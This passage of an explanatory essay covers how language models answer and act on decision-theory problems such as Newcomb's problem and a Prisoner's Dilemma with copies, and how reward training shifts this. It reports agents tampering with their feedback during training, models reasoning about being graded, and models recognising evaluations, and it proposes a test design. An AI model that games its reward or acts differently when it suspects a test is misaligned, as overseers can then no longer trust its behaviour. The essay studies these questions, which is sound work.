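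A model can give an "EDT answer" without supporting EDT. A comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of that model's system card, explains that few questions in the dataset separate EDT from functional decision theory (FDT). FDT treats a choice as the output of an algorithm that copies and predictors may also run, and like EDT it recommends one-boxing. When asked directly, some recent models say they prefer FDT.

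A "CDT answer" doesn't always indicate support for CDT, either. Emery Cooper examined the questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with EDT. Sixteen of them also tested something other than the model's decision theory. In one, an assistant notices that a program will train an agent to behave more as CDT recommends. Opus answered all four times that the assistant doesn't have to warn the programmer. This counts as the CDT answer, but someone who favours EDT could give it too. Cooper thought that EDT and FDT agreed on 13 of the other 17 questions, so Opus did seem to depart from both on those 13.

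Answers can also depend on wording. In one informal test, Claude Fable 5 took both boxes when asked in the ordinary way, but one box when told to ignore what philosophers think. jacktlab warns in *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* that a model's stated reasons may not be its actual reasons, and that we need further tests to find out how it behaves.

### What language models do

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested models' choices instead of their opinions. Nine models played a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, as in the earlier example of two copies of one program. Before each choice, the researchers gave the model a score from 0% to 100% for its similarity to the other player, and they collected ten choices from each model at each score.

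| Model | What it did as the similarity score rose |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Always defected at 0%, and began always cooperating somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Defected at every score, including 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated most often at a score of 80%, in 70% of choices, and then fell back to 0% |
| GPT-4o | Mixed both actions at every score, and cooperated slightly more often as the score rose |

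When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. The six models in the top row therefore responded to the score roughly as EDT would recommend. In their written reasoning, they usually cited their own payoff rather than the good of both players, and some treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice.

Whether this reasoning favours cooperation depends on b, the probability that the other player makes the same choice. As before, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. The most common assumption in the models' reasoning was that the other player would otherwise defect. Cooperating is then worth 2b and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better if b is above 0.5. In a few cases, the assumption was that the other player would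 otherwise do the opposite. Cooperating is still worth 2b, but defecting is worth b + 3(1 − b) = 3 − 2b, so b has to be above 0.75.

GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whose choice it couldn't affect, and so defected, as CDT recommends. The informal checks of Newcomb's problem used different models, so this isn't direct evidence of a model saying one thing and doing another. But even if similar models say they would take one box, a designer shouldn't assume that a model will cooperate with a near-copy.

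Cooperation isn't good evidence of EDT either. Kundu and colleagues told some models that the similarity score came from dice rolls or coin tosses. Such a score gives no information about what the other player will do, so an agent following EDT should ignore it. Of the five models tested, Gemini and Claude still cooperated at high scores. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly identified the score as noise, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score reached 100%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated in some cases when told only that a score existed but was unavailable.

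Models also overestimated how similar they were when they judged it themselves. After reading each other's answers and reasoning on a very difficult exam, they rated each other as highly similar, even though their answers often differed. Even a model that followed EDT perfectly would make poor choices with such estimates.

These experiments didn't reward the models for their choices. To see what such rewards might do, suppose two copies of a learner play each other and draw their choices separately from the same policy. If that policy cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 2p and defecting earns 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Defecting always earns 1 more, so a value-based learner can settle only on defection, although two copies that always cooperate earn 2 each instead of 1. Researchers trained Kimi K2.6 in environments resembling this game and then gave it the attitude questions from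 DTBench. Its answers changed from supporting only EDT to supporting only CDT on 24 questions, and changed the other way on 2. Training by reward can therefore change which decision theory a model's answers support.

### Does a trained agent seek its score?

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner objected to the assumption that training by reward produces an agent whose goal is reward. During training, rewards strengthen whatever computations led to the rewarded actions. The resulting agent may act on habits or goals that happened to earn rewards, without representing the reward itself.

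If Turner is right about a particular agent, Oesterheld's results may describe what its training encourages but not how it chooses. Suppose an overseer who sees only the action has trained an agent to take one box, and then tells it that she is switching from the conditional formula to the causal one. An agent that seeks a high score will take both boxes as soon as it understands the change, whereas an agent with a habit of one-boxing will keep taking one box until further training changes the habit. Christiano hoped that an overseer could correct an approval-directed agent by changing her mind, but she would also have to retrain an agent that acts from habit.

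Turner's objection is weaker against agents that choose actions based on the reward they predict. A value-based learner does this using explicit estimates of future reward, and Bell and colleagues' theorem applies to it whether or not we say that it wants reward. An agent that plans with a model of its reward does it too. The objection matters more for policy gradient methods, which can change an agent's behaviour without giving it any estimate of reward to use.

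An agent that tampers with its feedback during training may want high feedback, or may merely have acquired a habit of tampering because it earned rewards. The ordinary agent in the experiment by Uesato and colleagues pushed the blocks that stored its feedback, and either explanation would fit that behaviour.

There is more direct evidence that some language models represent the grader. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports significant rates of reasoning about being graded, which the model doesn't always put into words. This awareness increased during training and was lower in deployment settings. When the researchers suppressed it by altering the model's internal activity, the model communicated differently in coding tasks, so the awareness affects some of what it does. But an agent can know that someone is grading it, and adjust how it writes, without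 choosing its actions to get the highest grade.

### A test for the designer

A designer can test for both things at once by giving an agent the same Newcomb-like choice under different kinds of scoring. Suppose the predictor forecasts the act with 90% accuracy, the payoffs are 10 or 0 for one box and 15 or 5 for both, and the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty before the choice. The designer explains one of three scoring rules to the agent:

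- Outcome-based: the score is the amount the agent receives.
- Action-based, conditional formula: one box scores 9 and both boxes score 6.
- Action-based, causal formula: one box scores 5 and both boxes score 10.

In the action-based versions, the agent should know the formula but not see the final scores, since otherwise it could simply pick the larger number. It should also know that the overseer won't see the money. The earlier table of eight combinations gives the predictions for agents that seek their score, and we can add agents with a fixed habit:

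| Agent | Outcome-based | Action-based, conditional | Action-based, causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks its score, uses EDT | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| Seeks its score, uses CDT | Both boxes | One box | Both boxes |
| Always takes one box | One box | One box | One box |
| Always takes both boxes | Both boxes | Both boxes | Both boxes |

The action-based versions show whether the agent responds to its score, and the outcome-based version then shows which decision theory it uses to do so. With the outcome-based version alone, the designer couldn't tell an EDT agent from one that always takes one box. An agent that doesn't change its choice between the action-based versions may also have misunderstood them, so the designer should first check that the agent can predict its scores. A separate version that states the scores would help distinguish an agent that ignores its score from one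 that can't calculate it.

The designer shouldn't train the agent on the results during the test. With this predictor, taking one box earns 9 on average and taking both earns 6, so an ordinary learner scored on outcomes would come to take one box even if it started out using CDT. To study learning, the designer can run a separate experiment with one predictor that forecasts the act and another that forecasts only the policy.

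For a language model, the designer could make a predictor by running the model in advance on the same prompt with the same random seed and reversing the recorded choice 10% of the time. A run with a different seed would provide information only about the policy. If the predictor forecasts only the policy and the overseer knows that policy, she learns nothing more about the box from the action. Her action-based formulas then agree, giving 10p for one box and 10p + 5 for both boxes.

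The choice should also look unfamiliar, because a model may recognise two boxes and a predictor and repeat an answer from its training text. The designer could describe two suppliers, one of whom has already used a forecast to decide what to deliver, and vary the wording and the order of the options. But disguising the story won't hide that it is a test, and Anthropic reports that its models often recognise evaluations. The designer should therefore compare the results with similar choices in the agent's ordinary work, where it has less reason to suspect a test.
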